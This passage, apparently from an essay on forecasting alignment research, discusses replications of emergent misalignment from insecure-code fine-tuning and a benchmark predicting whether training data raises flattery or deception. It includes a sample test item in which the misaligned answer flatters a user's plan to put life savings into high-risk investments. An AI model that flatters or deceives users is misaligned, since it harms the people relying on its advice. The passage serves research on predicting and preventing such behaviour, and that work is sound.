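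Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment. The effect held in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13 percentage points on their own set of 240 prompts. They also trained 12 open models, each twice with different random starting conditions. Two showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once. A forecasting question about whether an open model would show the effect would therefore have resolved yes for five of the 12 if one appearance was enough, but for two if the effect had to be consistent. The two models that showed it both times have more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and most open models that researchers study are much smaller.

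*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports another reason for caution. A few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the team later traced most of this effect to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the team evened out the lengths, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

A forecaster who expected the result to hold in GPT-4o and weaken elsewhere would have been about right, and could have reached that forecast just by noticing that the headline figure came from eight hand-picked questions. The original work reported both rates. Doubting the result only because it was surprising would have led to a wrong forecast for GPT-4o.

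### Forecasting misalignment from training data

Surprises like this led Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, to ask whether a forecaster who reads the training data can predict misalignment before anyone trains the model. They built more than 5,000 questions by training 17 language models on 32 datasets and checking each for 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. Each question is whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase the rate of a given behaviour, and by more than harmless training would.

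The test for each behaviour was 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. In one question, a financial adviser wants the AI to approve of putting an entire life's savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer is to praise the idea. The models answered every question 20 times.

For the main test, Chen and colleagues held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so forecasters had to predict how a stronger model would react to data they had no results for. The table gives two scores for 426 test questions. One is the AUC, which measures how well a forecaster ranks the cases and is 0.5 for random guessing.

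| Forecaster | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| The model about to be trained, forecasting itself | 0.45 | – |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| The same four signals, combined by a fitted formula | 0.80 | 0.134 |

A logistic regression weighs the four simple signals. The first is the base rate of this bad behaviour in past training runs, and the second is how often the model already behaves that way before training. For the other two, an AI system reads a sample of the dataset and writes a report on it, and a second step scores how strongly the data pushes the model towards this behaviour and towards misbehaviour of any kind. The regression also beat a forecaster that could see how weaker models had reacted to the same data.

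GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts show why the fitted formula matters. Given the same four signals, the model ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula did, but its Brier score was worse than the 0.172 from always predicting 22%, the share of test cases in which the behaviour increased. A human forecaster could easily make the same mistake, recognising which datasets are dangerous but assigning the wrong probabilities.

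Nobody tested human forecasters on these questions, so we can only guess how generalists would do. The leading models that did so poorly when asked directly had seen what a generalist would see: 100 examples from the dataset, a definition of the behaviour and a description of the model. They probably also knew far more machine learning than a typical generalist.

The successful method also depended on emergent misalignment, a discovery nobody had foreseen. It relies most on the general push towards misbehaviour, a signal that comes from research into why emergent misalignment happens. A forecaster in 2024 would have had no reason to include that signal, and no past training runs to take a base rate from.

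A forecaster could also be very good on this benchmark without being able to predict how a model will treat its users, because the outcomes are narrower than they sound. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove harmful examples from a real training set, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers. But in longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

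### What a non-specialist can add to each type of question

People who follow AI closely have forecast its test scores well a year ahead, and a generalist who extends the trend can do nearly as well. Alignment has few scores that stay comparable from year to year. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on who judges the answers, the cut-off for calling one misaligned, and the prompts. It also finds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed. Later researchers got malicious answers 40% of the time by training on bad medical or financial advice, compared with 5.9% in earlier work, but a trend line through those two figures would reflect a change of method. A non-specialist can help by insisting that a question name the test, the judge and the cut-off. Extending the trend is reasonable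 if all three are fixed and several past scores exist, but otherwise there isn't much to forecast from.

**Whether a finding replicates** looks like the most promising type of question for outsiders, because the paper already exists and some signs of weakness take little technical knowledge to spot. Outsiders can check whether the team chose its examples before seeing the results, how many models it tested, and whether it repeated the training. In interpretability, they can also check whether the team ran its method on a network with random weights, much as a forecaster of psychology results looks at the sample size. Such a network has learned nothing, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains that several popular methods can still produce plausible explanations of it. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish, in which standard analysis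 found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

Counting independent examples also helps. Cammarata now thinks the field misread a circuit that was the only one published at the time, and knows of no second one published since. Outsiders lack a base rate because nobody has replicated hundreds of alignment findings, as researchers have in psychology.

**Which method wins.** Specialists who thought for a few minutes did no better than chance at picking the better of two research ideas, and leading language models did little better than chance on most of Chen and colleagues' questions. Systems trained on past results did much better in both cases. A generalist who saw only descriptions of two methods would probably add nothing. One who collected the results of similar experiments and counted which kind of method tended to win could add a good deal, though that is closer to research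 than to forecasting. Chen and colleagues' formula stopped improving after about 1,000 past results, which is more than most parts of the field could supply.

Funders most want forecasts of whether a research agenda will matter, and these are the forecasts for which there is least evidence. The Superalignment markets resolved on an organisational event, and the natural abstractions market depends on one person's opinion. Outsiders can reasonably forecast events around an agenda, such as whether its team will still exist in three years or whether other researchers will have adopted its methods. They can also remind a funder that most research programmes produce nothing important in four years, if that is true of this field. There is no evidence that they can tell a good agenda from a bad one by reading about it.

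### For and against asking generalists

The best argument for asking generalists is that insiders in this field predict its results so poorly that a funder gains little by deferring to them. Insiders did not expect emergent misalignment, and many accepted an account of neurons that a founder of the field now rejects. They also read the same papers and often work on the agenda in question, so averaging their forecasts would not remove their shared errors. Generalists have no career at stake and are used to asking how often the beliefs a field holds confidently turn out to be wrong.

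If insiders cannot foresee a result, perhaps nobody can. Outsiders would also have been reading the insiders' papers. According to Cammarata, a 2023 study of a small language model gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14, and another study that year found that only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model were interpretable. A generalist who read both would have concluded that interpreting single neurons was hopeless, with better grounds than most people.

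The generalist could have held the conclusion less firmly. Suppose insiders in 2023 gave a 5% chance that neurons would prove mostly readable, and a generalist raised it to 20% on the general principle that researchers in young fields change their minds. If neurons are readable, the generalist's log score is better by 1.39, and if they are not, it is worse by 0.17. The adjustment improves the generalist's average score if the field overturns beliefs of this kind more than about 11% of the time. Nobody has measured how often this happens in alignment, but 11% is a low threshold for a field whose researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts.

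The best argument against using generalists to forecast alignment research is that a funder has no way to find the right ones. Superforecasters earned the name on hundreds of scored questions about world events, and in 2022 they were less accurate than specialists on all four AI questions that resolved. The alignment questions a funder cares about resolve a few at a time, years later, and often by someone's opinion, so the funder would be paying for skill shown on other kinds of questions. Specialists would also have to write the questions and explain the background, which takes time from the field's scarcest people.

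Part of this objection no longer holds, because some alignment experiments are now cheap enough to run in large numbers. A funder could ask a group of generalists and a group of alignment researchers to forecast how training on each of a set of new datasets would change models' behaviour, then train the models and run the regression for added signal, all within weeks. Chen and colleagues' formula would be a demanding baseline. The funder would need many datasets, though, because in Chen and colleagues' results the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or behaviour. A hundred questions about the same five datasets would therefore amount to little more than five independent tests.

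If generalists did well on such a test, that would be a good reason to use their forecasts for that kind of experiment. It would be a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts about natural abstractions, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament who were most accurate about the next few years had no distinctive view of the decades after.
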